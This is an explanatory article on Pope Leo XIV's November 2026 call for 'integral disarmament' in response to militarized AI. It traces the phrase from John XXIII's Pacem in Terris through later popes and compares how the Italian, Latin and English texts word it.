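# Pope Leo XIV's call for "integral disarmament" and AI weapons

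## What did Pope Leo XIV say on 26 November 2026?

On 26 November 2026 Pope Leo XIV, head of the Catholic Church since May 2025, gave an address at the Vatican on religion and peace. He warned that militarized AI increasingly leaves decisions about life and death to machines, and said people need to rediscover "integral disarmament" in response to this and other challenges. The phrase means disarmament that covers people's fears, attitudes and words as well as their weapons, an idea with roots in John XXIII's *Pacem in Terris* of 1963.

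Leo was speaking to the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, the department of the Holy See that looks after the Church's relations with other religions. In August 2026 the dicastery organised a first conference of Christians and Confucians in South Korea, and in October its prefect, Cardinal George Jacob Koovakad, visited the United Kingdom (Adibuah, *Papa Leão XIV alerta*, 2026). The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, takes part in diplomacy and can join treaties. In September 2025 its delegate gave a speech to the UN General Assembly, *Better Together* (Holy See Mission, 2025), that recalled Leo's first public words as pope, a wish for peace. A pope who talks about weapons therefore speaks both as a religious teacher and as the head of a body that deals with governments.

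The occasion was the dicastery's 15th plenary assembly, a meeting of its whole membership. It ran in Rome from 24 to 26 November with Koovakad in the chair and closed with a private audience with the pope, according to InfoVaticana's *El Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso celebra del 24 al 26* (2026). Leo received the members in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace. Under the 2022 constitution of the Vatican's departments, such assemblies should be held every two years, as Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo*, a news report from the following day, pointed out, although The Catholic Herald's *Authentic interreligious dialogue does not compromise the Gospel, says Pope* (2026) called this one "annual". The dicastery has held them less often than that on average, with 15 since Paul VI founded it in 1964.

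The members had spent the three days on the theme "The Contribution of Interreligious Dialogue to Educating for Unarmed and Disarming ...". The last four words are Leo's own phrase, or close to it. A Vatican press release, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Theme of the Message for World Day of Peace 2026* (2025), explained that an unarmed peace does not rest on fear, threats or weapons, and that a disarming peace can resolve conflicts, open hearts and create trust. "Disarming" therefore describes the effect of peace on other people, who may lay down their own weapons in response.

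### The argument of the address

The Vatican published the address in Italian, as Leone XIV's *Partecipanti alla Plenaria del Dicastero per il Dialogo Interreligioso* (2026), and in English. The English wording of the key sentences below comes from Catholic Culture's long extracts.

Leo began by explaining why the Catholic Church talks to other religions. He said that God wants everyone to be saved, that this plan reaches its fullness in Jesus, and that dialogue is part of the Church's mission to lead people to Christ. "Thus understood correctly", dialogue neither compromises the Gospel nor weakens the missionary calling. He was answering a worry some Catholics have had for decades, that if the Church respects other faiths, it has no reason to try to convert anyone. He drew on *Nostra Aetate*, the declaration on non-Christian religions that the Second Vatican Council, a gathering of the world's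 bishops, issued on 28 October 1965. It commits the Church to reject nothing that is "true and holy" in other traditions. The same dicastery and two other departments had recently discussed these questions at length in the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *A Journey of Hope* (2026), a note for the declaration's sixtieth anniversary.

Leo then said that peoples and nations have never had more connections, yet fear, rivalry and exclusion keep driving them apart. He listed three challenges to the work of peace: armed conflicts, weakening trust in cooperation among many states, and the manipulation of religion for political ends. Many people, he said, want harmony but feel powerless. In response, he repeated an appeal from his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on AI and the human person, for people to meet, talk and negotiate. He added, from the same document, that a message of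 peace lies at the centre of the great spiritual traditions.

He turned to AI and integral disarmament only after that, and then to education, which the assembly had met to discuss. He said concord is a gift of God that people must also cultivate by forming consciences, until it becomes "an interior disposition", a settled way of treating others with respect for their dignity. Because fear and prejudice spread easily, especially in digital settings, he said young people need help to communicate responsibly.

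Leo finished by saying that education for peace will last only if all Catholics share responsibility for it, and that dialogue cannot be left to specialists. InfoVaticana's *León XIV pide al Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso un diálogo* (2026) lists families, parishes, schools and workplaces as the places where he said it belongs. He did not want dialogue to be merely a tactic, and he asked each local church to build trust, mutual understanding and fraternity patiently and according to its own circumstances. He offered no evidence on whether such work changes attitudes to war.

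### The passage on AI

The paragraph on AI has five sentences, and Leo named AI only in the first of them. The wording repays slow reading.

"Peace is also at risk", he began. The "also" (*inoltre* in the Italian) links this paragraph to the one before and adds to the wars, distrust and political abuse of religion that Leo had already named.

Leo said the risk comes from "further technological advances that promote the militarization of artificial intelligence". He was objecting here to the military use of AI and to the advances that encourage it. He did not call AI itself a threat to peace, and he named no country, company or weapon.

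Leo then referred to "decisions concerning life and death being increasingly entrusted to machines", the part of his remarks that most concerns the control of weapons. "Increasingly" describes a trend; Leo did not say that machines already decide alone, or how often they do. His description fits two kinds of technology, and he did not say which he had in mind. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who gives the order. "Concerning" is broad enough to cover both, since a ranked list of targets concerns life and death even when an officer has to approve each strike. With an autonomous weapon, there may be no person choosing the particular target, whereas a person using decision-support software does choose but may have little time or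 means to check what it proposes.

The second sentence starts with "These challenges to concord, and others that come from technological advancement". The plural means that militarized AI is one reason among several for what follows, and it would be a mistake to read integral disarmament as Leo's name for an AI policy. It's not entirely clear whether "these" includes the wars and distrust of the previous paragraph or only the dangers of technology, but on either reading AI is not the only challenge.

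Leo said that all these challenges "invite us to rediscover the meaning" of integral disarmament. He treated the term as one he had inherited, putting it in quotation marks and speaking of rediscovering its meaning, but he did not define it. "Integral" is a common word in Catholic teaching, where it means whole or complete, reaching every side of a person. The department that explained the "disarming peace" formula, for example, has "integral human development" in its name.

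Leo then said that integral disarmament "cannot be achieved only through political agreements or the reduction of weapons alone". Taken strictly, this means only that agreements are not enough, which leaves open whether he thinks them necessary or even useful. But in the same address he counted the loss of trust in multilateral cooperation among the threats to peace and urged people to negotiate, both of which would be odd if he thought agreements didn't matter.

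Leo's statements outside the hall also support reading "not only treaties" as treaties and something more. On 30 October, he urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, as *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports. Those states meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. His message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026 had already paired integral disarmament with "the disarming path of diplomacy", according to *Leo XIV*, by the Italian church news agency SIR.

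In the third sentence, Leo said that facing these challenges also takes a deep transformation of hearts and minds. In the fourth, he relied on John XXIII's teaching that nobody will be able to stop the arms race unless disarmament is thorough enough to reach people's souls. This is the boldest claim in the paragraph. His earlier point that treaties fall short of a very demanding goal is easy to grant, because no treaty could remove fear from anyone's mind. John's teaching makes inner change a condition of reaching a much more ordinary goal, an end to the arms race. This causal claim could be wrong, and a sceptic might ask whether rivals who still fear and dislike each other have sometimes managed to limit their weapons anyway.

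In the fifth sentence, Leo gives religions "an essential role", which includes "guarding against the growing temptation to weaponize even thoughts and words". He repeats, almost word for word, a line from *Pope Leo’s Message for the World Day of Peace, January 1, 2026*. This brought the argument back to his audience, who could do little about target-selection software but had some influence over how believers talk about one another.

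The paragraph contains no new policy, such as treaty text, a rule for Catholic soldiers or engineers, or a line between permitted and forbidden systems. Its sentences on machines and on thoughts and words refer to Leo's January message, and its sentence on the arms race refers to *Pacem in Terris*. He had been much more specific on 30 October, when Silverman quotes him as saying that decisions on life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". Readers can learn more from that appeal than from the November address about what Leo asks of governments on autonomous weapons.

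### How much authority the address carries

Catholics give some kinds of papal statement more weight than others. An encyclical, a long teaching letter, is among the most authoritative documents a pope ordinarily issues. Leo's first, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is dated 15 May 2026, and the Vatican presented it ten days later. It was also read well outside the Church. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, ran a feature on it, *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026), in its July issue.

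The yearly World Day of Peace message is a shorter text with an explicitly political readership. The US bishops' conference reported in *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace, hope* (2025) that Leo planned to give signed copies to visiting heads of state throughout 2026, and that Vatican ambassadors were to take it to government leaders in the countries where they serve. An address to a Vatican department ranks below both. Popes give many such talks, usually short ones on the theme of a meeting that has just ended, and rarely use them to settle a question.

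In *Lumen Gentium*, its 1964 constitution on the Church, the Second Vatican Council told Catholics to judge a pope's intention from the kind of document, how often he repeats a teaching, and his manner of speaking. The November address is a minor document, and its manner is gentle, since Leo "invites" his hearers to rediscover an idea rather than commanding them. It carries weight because it repeats earlier appeals. Leo had warned about machines and life-and-death decisions in January and again in October. At his weekly audience in St Peter's Square the day before the address, he had appealed for an end to wars and the arms race (ICN, *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race*). The address is good evidence of what Leo keeps coming back to, but the arguments behind it are in the longer documents.

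### What news outlets led with

Press reports gave different impressions of the address's subject. Several Catholic outlets led with evangelization. The Catholic Herald wrote in its headline that authentic dialogue does not compromise the Gospel, and Catholic Culture wrote in its own that dialogue is an expression of evangelization. InfoVaticana, a Spanish-language site, also led with the Gospel and the Church's mission, but mentioned the militarization of AI directly under its headline.

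Ishmael Adibuah's report for the Catholic broadcaster EWTN focused on disarmament. The version in Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) opens by presenting dialogue between religions as essential to ending the arms race, under a headline about disarming "hearts and nations". This merges two of Leo's sentences, one calling the role of religions essential and the other tying the disarming of souls to the arms race, but it stays close to the assembly's theme. The report mentions AI only in passing and does not use the phrase "integral disarmament". The Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo ran the same report in Portuguese under a more alarming headline, that even thoughts are being turned into weapons, but Adibuah's text makes clear that Leo had spoken of a growing temptation to do so.

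In Portugal, the news site Observador carried a report from the national agency Lusa that led with AI, *Papa alerta para militarização da IA e defende diálogo inter-religioso* (2026). The headline is accurate but emphasizes a subject that Leo named in one sentence. The line beneath it reports him speaking of "total" disarmament, which in Portuguese, as in English, suggests getting rid of every weapon. Leo's word was "integral", and he meant that disarmament has to reach the people who hold the weapons.

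## Where does the phrase "integral disarmament" come from?

The phrase comes from the Italian text of *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), which John XXIII published in April 1963. Leo cites paragraph 113, but the phrase doesn't appear there in the English version or the official Latin. Later popes have repeated the idea far more often than the exact words.

### A letter after the Cuban missile crisis

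In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and John appealed to both governments to preserve peace. His Secretary of State, Cardinal Amleto Cicognani, later said that Kennedy and Khrushchev had welcomed the appeal because it let them save face, according to *Il cinquantesimo anniversario della Pacem in terris*, an anniversary article in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica. On 23 November Pietro Pavan, a professor at the Lateran University in Rome, wrote in strict confidence to the pope's secretary to propose an encyclical on social and political questions. John assigned it to him, with world peace as its main subject. Cicognani dated John's idea for the encyclical later than some newspapers did, which placed it immediately after the crisis.

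On 6 January 1963 John spent about three hours alone with Pavan's 111-page typed draft and wrote in his diary that it was well made. Cicognani recalled that John found the first version too cold, which is why biblical passages were added. The pope's official theologian, Luigi Ciappi, raised five objections, none about disarmament. They covered matters such as religious freedom, the equality of women and cooperation with parties of communist origin. Guglielmo Zannoni then translated the text into Latin and struggled most with the passages on atomic war, a new subject for a Latinist.

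John XXIII signed the encyclical on 9 April. In his speech at the signing, *Discorso del Santo Padre Giovanni XXIII in occasione della firma dell'Enciclica* (1963), he said he had chosen to date it 11 April, Holy Thursday, when Christians remember the Last Supper. He was the first pope to address an encyclical to all people of good will as well as to Catholics. He had cancer and died on 3 June.

### Why disarmament has to reach people's souls

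John XXIII (1963) began the passage on disarmament by saying that the richer countries were making enormous stocks of weapons, which burdened their own people and left other countries without the help they needed to develop. He attributed this to the common belief that only an equal balance of arms could keep the peace. Whenever one country added to its arsenal, others felt they had to match it, even with atomic weapons. People lived in "constant fear" as a result, and John thought they had good reason to, because an accident could start a war even if nobody chose to.

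He demanded that governments end the arms race, cut their weapons stockpiles simultaneously, ban nuclear weapons, and agree on a disarmament programme with "an effective system of mutual control", which diplomats today would call verification.

John qualified all of this in the next paragraph, 113. He wrote that nobody can stop the arms race, reduce armaments or abolish them unless disarmament is "thoroughgoing and complete" and reaches "men's very souls". He said everyone must help rid people's minds of fear and the expectation of war, and that peace must then rest on a new principle, "mutual trust", instead of "an equal supply of armaments".

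He didn't explain how fear would wreck a disarmament treaty, but the preceding paragraphs suggest how. If governments stockpile weapons because they are afraid, an agreement that removes some of the weapons leaves the fear in place. A frightened government might hide part of its stock, build weapons the treaty doesn't cover, or rearm as soon as it can.

Rivals who trusted each other would hardly need to inspect each other's arsenals, yet John asked for both trust and inspection. He may have thought that one could lead to the other. In paragraph 129 he hoped that nations would come to recognise their natural ties through contact and negotiation, so the talks would come before the change of heart. This view is more modest than paragraph 113 suggests when read alone, and it fits better with the long history of treaties between states that distrusted each other.

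John was also less critical of deterrence than some of his successors. He accepted that "the monstrous power of modern weapons does indeed act as a deterrent". When governments claimed they were arming only to deter attack, he saw "no reason for disbelieving them".

### The Italian, Latin and English wording

The key sentence of paragraph 113 differs between the languages in ways that affect its meaning.

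| | Italian | Latin | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disarmament needed | *disarmo integrale* (integral disarmament) | *plenus expletusque* (full and completed) | "thoroughgoing and complete" |
| How deep it goes | *si smontano anche gli spiriti* (people dismantle their minds too) | *ipsos attingat animos* (it reaches minds themselves) | "reach men's very souls" |
| What has to go | *psicosi bellica* (war psychosis) | *metus atque anxia belli exspectatio* (fear and anxious expectation of war) | "fear and the anxious expectation of war" |
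| Prospects without it | *impossibili o quasi* (impossible or nearly so) | *non posse* (cannot be done) | "impossible" |

The exact phrase appears only in the Italian text. The Diocese of Turin printed it in its review in April 1963, so it isn't a later addition. The official Latin (John XXIII, 1963) uses two adjectives instead, and the English follows the Latin closely. The US bishops' National Catholic Welfare Conference published an English edition of *Pacem in Terris* (John XXIII, 1963) in Washington, with a translator's note that probably explains why. The editors started from the Vatican press's English translation, then made many changes to bring it closer to the official Latin when that arrived.

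The Italian is the better guide to the phrase, although the Latin carries more canonical authority. Zannoni made the Latin version from Pavan's draft, so the Italian is probably closer to what John read and approved in January. The Italian also defines the phrase. "Disarmo integrale" is followed by a semicolon and "se cioè" ("that is, if"), which introduces the clause about dismantling minds and dissolving the war psychosis. Without that clause, an Italian reader could take "disarmo integrale" to mean only the removal of every weapon. Sermig's *Not strength, but trust*, an English paraphrase from an Italian peace group, translates it as "complete disarmament", which is natural but loses the distinction. "Complete" has another drawback in English, because the United Nations has used "general and complete disarmament" since 1959 for a goal that concerns only weapons and armed forces.

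Two Italian phrases soften John's claim. With "o quasi" ("or nearly so"), he says that ending the arms race without a change of minds is impossible or almost impossible. The other phrase, "nello stesso tempo" ("at the same time"), suggests that people should disarm their minds while governments disarm. Neither phrase appears in the Latin or the English.

The same confusion appears in Leo's own texts. *Peace be with you all* (Leo XIV, 2025), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, called John "the first pope to advocate" integral disarmament and then quoted paragraph 113. The phrase does not occur in the English version of that quotation, but it does in the Italian, which the Diocese of San Miniato (2025) reproduced as a leaflet. In the Italian text of the November 2026 address, Leone XIV used "disarmo integrale" but paraphrased John's teaching in words that match the English.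 He referred to people's "anima" (soul) where the 1963 Italian has "spiriti", and he left out "or nearly so". The address therefore makes a stronger claim about the arms race than John's Italian text does.

Others had wanted to disarm minds before John. In 1931 the Polish government proposed "moral disarmament" to the League of Nations, meaning changes to things like schoolbooks, broadcasting and the press, and the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932 set up a committee on it. The 1945 constitution of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, states that "wars begin in the minds of men". John's original contribution was to put this idea at the centre of papal teaching on weapons and to call such disarmament "integral".

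### "Integral" and the whole person

Paul VI gave the best-known explanation of "integral" in Catholic teaching. In *Populorum Progressio*, his 1967 encyclical on poor countries, he wrote that development can't mean economic growth alone. To be authentic, it must be "integrale" in the Italian, promoting every person and the whole person. (The Vatican's English translation has "well rounded", so the word "integral" is again missing in English.) A country's growth therefore isn't authentic development if most of its people stay poor, or if they are well fed but have no schooling, freedom or spiritual life.

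Paul wrote this four years after *Pacem in Terris*, so it can't be where John got the word. Catholic thinkers had been using it in a similar sense for decades, most famously the French philosopher Jacques Maritain in *Integral Humanism* (1936). Still, Paul's definition fits John's passage well. "Every person" matches John's insistence that all parties disarm together and that everyone help to banish fear, and "the whole person" matches his demand that disarmament go beyond weapons.

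Money also connects the two ideas. John had complained in 1963 that arms spending deprived poor countries of help, and Paul proposed a world fund for the destitute, paid for with part of what states spend on arms. The Holy See Mission renewed that proposal at the United Nations in September 2025. Francis also connected *Pacem in Terris* with development. In 2013, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Pacem in terris riletta mezzo secolo dopo*, he said that the encyclical's foundation in God obliges everyone to promote justice and contribute to "integral human development". The two phrases are similar enough to be confused. Presentation Ministries, a small American devotional publisher, gives the title of the Vatican's 2017 disarmament symposium as "Prospects for a World Free of Nuclear Weapons and for Integral Development".

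### From the Second Vatican Council to Benedict XVI

The bishops of the Second Vatican Council discussed disarmament in *Gaudium et Spes*, their 1965 constitution on the Church in the modern world, focusing mainly on modern weapons of mass destruction. In a passage that Leo quotes in his 2026 peace message, they warned that people who possess such weapons run the "risk of perpetrating crimes like these", and that "an inexorable chain of events" may then lead them to urge others to even worse atrocities. They called the arms race "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity", and wanted states to disarm by agreement and at an equal pace, with workable safeguards. They added that "we all need a change of heart". The bishops included both parts of John's idea but didn't use his term to join them.

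Two months before the Council issued the constitution, Paul VI told the UN General Assembly that if the delegates wanted to be brothers they should "let the arms fall from your hands". He was talking about offensive weapons, which he thought cause nightmares, distrust and hostile plans even before anyone fires them. This reverses the emphasis of *Pacem in Terris*, which mostly treats fear as the cause of weapons. If both are right, fear and weapons increase each other, and there is a case for starting to disarm without waiting for people's hearts to change.

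In 1978 Paul VI sent a message to the UN's first special session on disarmament. Four years later John Paul II (1982), in *Messaggio di Giovanni Paolo II alla II Sessione Speciale delle Nazioni Unite*, asked whether the world had met the hopes Paul expressed then, and found the answer neither very reassuring nor very encouraging. His message is best known for conceding that nuclear deterrence could be "morally acceptable" as "a step on the way toward a progressive disarmament" (quoted in CPNN's *Pope Francis denounces nuclear weapons possession*). Here "progressive" means in stages, and "disarmament" means giving up weapons. He addressed the inner side of disarmament elsewhere, choosing "From a new heart, peace is born" as the theme for the 1984 World Day of Peace and writing that it is "man who kills and not his sword".

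Benedict XVI also spoke of "progressive disarmament". CPNN, a peace news network, quotes him encouraging work towards a world without nuclear weapons, "whose presence alone threatens the life of the planet" and the "integral development" of present and future generations. That sentence contains both "integral" and "disarmament", but "integral" describes development. CPNN counts the remark as a condemnation of possession, which stretches it a little, since Benedict called the presence of the weapons a threat but did not say that owning them was wrong. The full phrase appeared during his papacy in April 2008, when the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, a Vatican office, held a seminar called "Disarmament, Development and Peace: Prospects for Integral Disarmament". Benedict sent a message to the seminar, which few people outside the Church noticed.

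### Francis and the 2017 symposium

The next meeting drew much more attention. In January 2017 Francis merged that office and three others into the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, and on 10 and 11 November the new dicastery held an international symposium, "Prospects for a World Free of Nuclear Weapons and for Integral Disarmament". Four months earlier, 122 states had voted at the UN to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the Holy See had been among the first to ratify it. The Holy See's *Audience with the participants in the International Symposium on Disarmament* (2017) listed the expected participants as eleven winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, the "chiefs" of the United Nations and NATO, and diplomats from states including Russia, the United States, South Korea and Iran. Afterwards, the Archeparchy of Pittsburgh's *Peace, dialogue held hostage by nuclear weapons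 threat, pope says* called the participants from the two organisations only "top officials".

In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, Francis (2017) acknowledged the pessimism around disarmament, then went further than his predecessors. He said the threat of using nuclear weapons "as well as their very possession is to be firmly condemned". As the Archeparchy of Pittsburgh explained, popes had for years accepted deterrence as long as governments were working in earnest towards a complete ban, and Francis now seemed to be withdrawing that acceptance. His reason, close to John's, was that nuclear weapons serve "a mentality of fear" that affects the whole human race as well as the parties to a conflict. He quoted paragraph 113 and called John's teaching "ever valid".

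Critics usually call such goals utopian. In *Pope Francis*, a report by the Italian agency SIR, Francis answered that integral disarmament is "not utopia but sound realism". In the English extract that Presentation Ministries published, however, he accepted the word but said that effective and inclusive progress "can achieve the utopia" of a world free of deadly weapons. Neither remark is evidence that the goal can be achieved.

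The symposium brought the phrase to public attention, but the listings of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development show no sign of a lasting programme. Its page for the tag "disarmament" has ten items dated between January 2020 and September 2023. Only one has the phrase in its title, "Advancing Integral Disarmament in Times of Pandemic", from March 2021. Three others name nuclear weapons or nuclear deterrence. The rest cover varied subjects, including Colombia's national day of reconciliation, a call for peace talks in Mexico and new technologies after the pandemic.

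Francis returned to the exact phrase in April 2023, for the encyclical's sixtieth anniversary. Catholic News Service's *On 60th anniversary of 'Pacem in Terris,' pope calls for disarmament* quotes him as writing that the world needs what John "called 'integral disarmament'", and that true peace "can only be built in mutual trust". His next words follow the 1963 Italian text almost clause by clause, so here at least he repeated John's definition along with the phrase.

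In the same article he urged people to "disarm" and "demilitarize" hearts and to remove "poison and resentment", the National Catholic Reporter reported. This idea is related to integral disarmament in John's sense but narrower, because John's also requires governments to give up weapons. Andrea Tornielli, the Vatican's editorial director, treated the state of the heart as a sign of the encyclical's neglect, writing in *A timely but neglected encyclical* (2023) that a world of piecemeal wars has failed to "disarm the heart". Shortly before his death in 2025, Francis called for disarming words as well.

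Francis was still concerned with weapons. In September 2023 the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences and the Peace Research Institute Oslo held a conference on John's encyclical. In his message to the participants, *A prophetic admonition*, Francis (2023) described a world "still in the grip of a third world war". He was glad that they were concentrating on the encyclical's disarmament passages and expected them to study current "military and technological threats" (Holy See Press Office, 2023). John's worry about technology had been almost entirely nuclear.

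### What had changed by 2025

By 2025 the Vatican's objection to the balance of arms was much the same as John's. That September, the Holy See's delegate told the UN that peace can't consist merely in "maintaining a balance of power between adversaries", and that rearmament makes people more afraid. He listed building trust among the first steps to peace. Like John, he asked for treaties and smaller stockpiles, but he could now name existing treaties, and he complained that states were leaving them.

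The Church's judgement on nuclear deterrence had hardened. John accepted that nuclear weapons deter, and John Paul II tolerated them for a time. In 2025 the delegate called possessing them "deeply immoral", and Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, said the Holy See had prepared a document on the immorality of both using and possessing them, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope* (2025).

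The emphasis on who should disarm had also shifted. John wanted everyone's cooperation but begged "above all the rulers of States" to act. In December 2025 Cardinal Michael Czerny, head of the dicastery that held the symposium, presented Leo's peace message to the press. In *Presentation of the Message for the World Day of Peace 2026*, Czerny (2025) called fear "the fundamental hindrance to disarmament", a view consistent with John's. But he traced much of the problem to "our own inner, small-scale belligerence", and said that "we" meant all of us and not only leaders. In the message itself, Leo insisted that none of this should detract from "the importance of the political dimension", and cited John's call for lasting treaties.

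A wider meaning gives ordinary people something to do, but it makes success harder to recognise, because nobody can count fears the way inspectors count warheads. Leo extended the word "disarm" from nuclear weapons to AI in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. That made the problem worse, because much of what makes an AI system dangerous is software that people can copy.

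## How has Leo XIV used the word "disarm"?

Leo XIV has used "disarm" to mean giving up weapons, freeing AI from people who would use it to dominate or outdo others, and ridding hearts and words of hostility. He used the word in his first greeting as pope in May 2025 but did not apply it to AI until a year later. By November 2026 he was again speaking mainly of disarming weapons and hearts, and he cited AI as one reason to disarm.

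### The greeting of 8 May 2025

From the balcony of St Peter's on the evening of his election, Leo wished the crowd the peace of the risen Christ, "unarmed and disarming, humble and persevering" (*First “Urbi et Orbi” Blessing of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2025). Most of what he said about peace concerned dialogue, building bridges and going forward "without fear", and he did not mention arsenals, treaties or technology.

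In Italian the two adjectives are *disarmata* and *disarmante*, both from the verb "to disarm". The Vatican's English translation uses "unarmed" for the first, while a Catholic News Service caption on the US bishops' conference website uses "disarmed". A disarmed person has given up or lost a weapon, whereas an unarmed person may never have owned one, so "unarmed" suits Jesus and "disarmed" suits a state that already has an army. The Italian word covers both meanings, and Leo also uses it when he says that AI must be *disarmata*. English readers can easily miss the connection because they read about an "unarmed" peace and a "disarmed" AI.

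### The message for 1 January 2026

Leo explained the greeting at length in his message for the World Day of Peace. The message is the main source of his November address, in which he cited it three times. The central part of the message has two sections, "An unarmed peace" and "A disarming peace".

The first part begins with the arrest of Jesus, who told those defending him by force to put the sword away. Leo XIV wrote that the disciples, Peter first among them, objected to this nonviolence, and that Christians since then have "too often been complicit" in tragedies. He argued that when people treat peace as a distant ideal, they stop being shocked by war and may even blame their rulers for not preparing for it enough. He described nuclear deterrence as resting on "fear and domination by force" instead of law, justice and trust.

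He supported this with figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks arms spending. World military expenditure rose by 9.4% in 2024, to $2,718 billion, or 2.5% of the world's economic output. Leo acknowledged that many governments present the increases as a justified response to outside threats. The figures don't show whether rearmament responds to threats or creates them, and his argument depends on it creating at least some. He also complained of campaigns in schools, universities and the media that teach people to see threats everywhere and to think of security only in terms of arms.

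Leo wrote that the military use of AI has worsened the tragedy of armed conflict. He said more and more politicians and commanders try "to shirk responsibility" by letting machines decide who lives and who dies. He put the word "delegated" in quotation marks when describing this, perhaps because people normally delegate a task to someone who can answer for it. He called the practice a betrayal of the legal and philosophical principles that protect every civilization. He also blamed "enormous concentrations of private economic and financial interests" for pushing states in this direction, but he named no company and gave no evidence of how the pressure works.

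Most of this blame is missing from the November address. In January Leo was clear that people hand these decisions over to machines, some of them to escape responsibility. In the Italian text of the November address, technological advances are the grammatical subject of the phrase about entrusting decisions to machines, and Leo mentioned neither evasive leaders nor private interests in that paragraph. Someone who knew only that wording might think technology takes over these decisions by itself.

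The second part of the message begins with "Goodness is disarming". Leo XIV suggested that this may be why God became a child, since "nothing has the power to change us as much as a child". Adults change their lives for a child who can't force them to do anything. To disarm someone in this sense is to make them lower their guard by posing no threat. This often happens between people, but Leo gave no example of a government that gave up its weapons because a rival had none.

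He then introduced John XXIII's idea of integral disarmament and added that it "can only be achieved through renewal of the heart and mind". His warning about weaponized thoughts and words, which came next, is narrower than it seems when quoted alone. His examples were people who drag "the language of faith into political battles", bless nationalism, or justify violence in the name of religion. He called this blasphemy and asked believers to refute it, above all by the way they live.

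Leo also asked governments for sincere negotiations, lasting treaties and stronger international institutions. He ended by hoping that the millions of pilgrims who had taken part in the Church's Jubilee, or holy year, would begin a "disarmament of heart, mind and life" within themselves.

AI appears in the part on unarmed peace, and integral disarmament appears in the part on disarming peace. Leo didn't connect the two directly until the November address.

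### What it means to disarm AI

Leo applied the word to AI in paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, in the encyclical's third chapter. The passage comes more than seventy paragraphs before his remarks on how digital technology is changing war, and almost ninety before those on human control of force. Shortly before it, he wrote that people are responsible for guiding AI, changing it and, when necessary, refusing some of its uses, a point he later recalled in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He also wrote that AI systems have no body and no experience of joy or pain. The passage's position and context suggest that it is about a kind of power that some people hold over others, of which weapons are one case.

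Leo explained the word at the presentation of the encyclical on 25 May, in a speech published as *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026). He said he had heard of increasingly autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively", and of algorithms that can deny people healthcare, jobs and security based on prejudiced data. What he heard convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed". He acknowledged that the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention, awaken consciences and indicate "paths forward".

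Leo defined disarming AI as freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". Death covers weapons, and exclusion covers algorithms that reject patients or job applicants. Domination is broader and could include any use of AI to control people who have no say in it. Leo seems to have used "logics" to mean the aims and habits of thought that lead people to build and use AI in these ways. Under this definition, people could disarm some AI systems by changing what they use them for and who is accountable for the results, without altering the software.

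Rivalry is one of these logics. Speaking to AI scientists on 30 October, Leo XIV said that people who see the development of AI merely as a race to win risk looking only at the finishing line and forgetting those left behind. He added that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. The language of disarmament fits this rivalry well, since John XXIII had described governments building weapons because other governments were doing so, and companies or states competing over AI can reason the same way even when their products have no military use.

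Readers have interpreted the passage differently. In her feature for the Arms Control Association, Maryann Cusimano Love read it mainly as a call for citizens, AI builders, governments and international bodies to share in decisions rather than leave them to "the tech elites alone". The Sunday Examiner's *‘The artificial intelligence should be disarmed’* (2026), a reflection in a Hong Kong Catholic newspaper, took Leo to want AI stripped "of its capacity to dominate, exploit, and kill". That goes beyond what he said at the presentation, where he spoke of the logic behind AI's use. People can change that logic and still use AI for rescue, but removing AI's capacity to help kill could also remove its capacity to rescue, because software that finds flood survivors in aerial photographs may also be able to find soldiers.

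He also said that disarming "is not enough. We must build." He said he had learned from the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he was a missionary, that rebuilding means restoring trust as well as replacing houses. He told his audience not to fear AI and admitted that the Church has no technical answers.

### The comparison with nuclear disarmament

At the presentation, Leo XIV said the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament because it knows that every great technical power can affect people's lives and so needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". He wanted AI disarmed "in a similar sense". But he added that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone and the common good.

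Nuclear weapons and nuclear energy are quite different models for AI. Supporters of nuclear disarmament want to eliminate all warheads, whereas governments keep nuclear power stations and regulate them. The Holy See has a policy for each. It backs the treaty that bans nuclear weapons and has also called for stronger safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to BusinessDay's *As Pope Leo urges the Church to bear witness to truth*. The agency's inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs.

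Autonomous weapons resemble warheads in this comparison, since Leo wants states to ban them. AI in general is more like nuclear energy, and disarming it would be closer to inspecting it than to abolishing it. The Holy See condemns even the possession of nuclear weapons, but Leo did not suggest at the presentation that owning an AI model was wrong. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was one of his guests there, and Leo accepted Olah's invitation to "walk together".

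The Holy See's position on nuclear verification closely resembles integral disarmament, which includes disarming hearts and minds. BusinessDay reports the Holy See's view that verification is insufficient unless states also deal with "the root causes of insecurity" through dialogue.

### Other speeches in 2026

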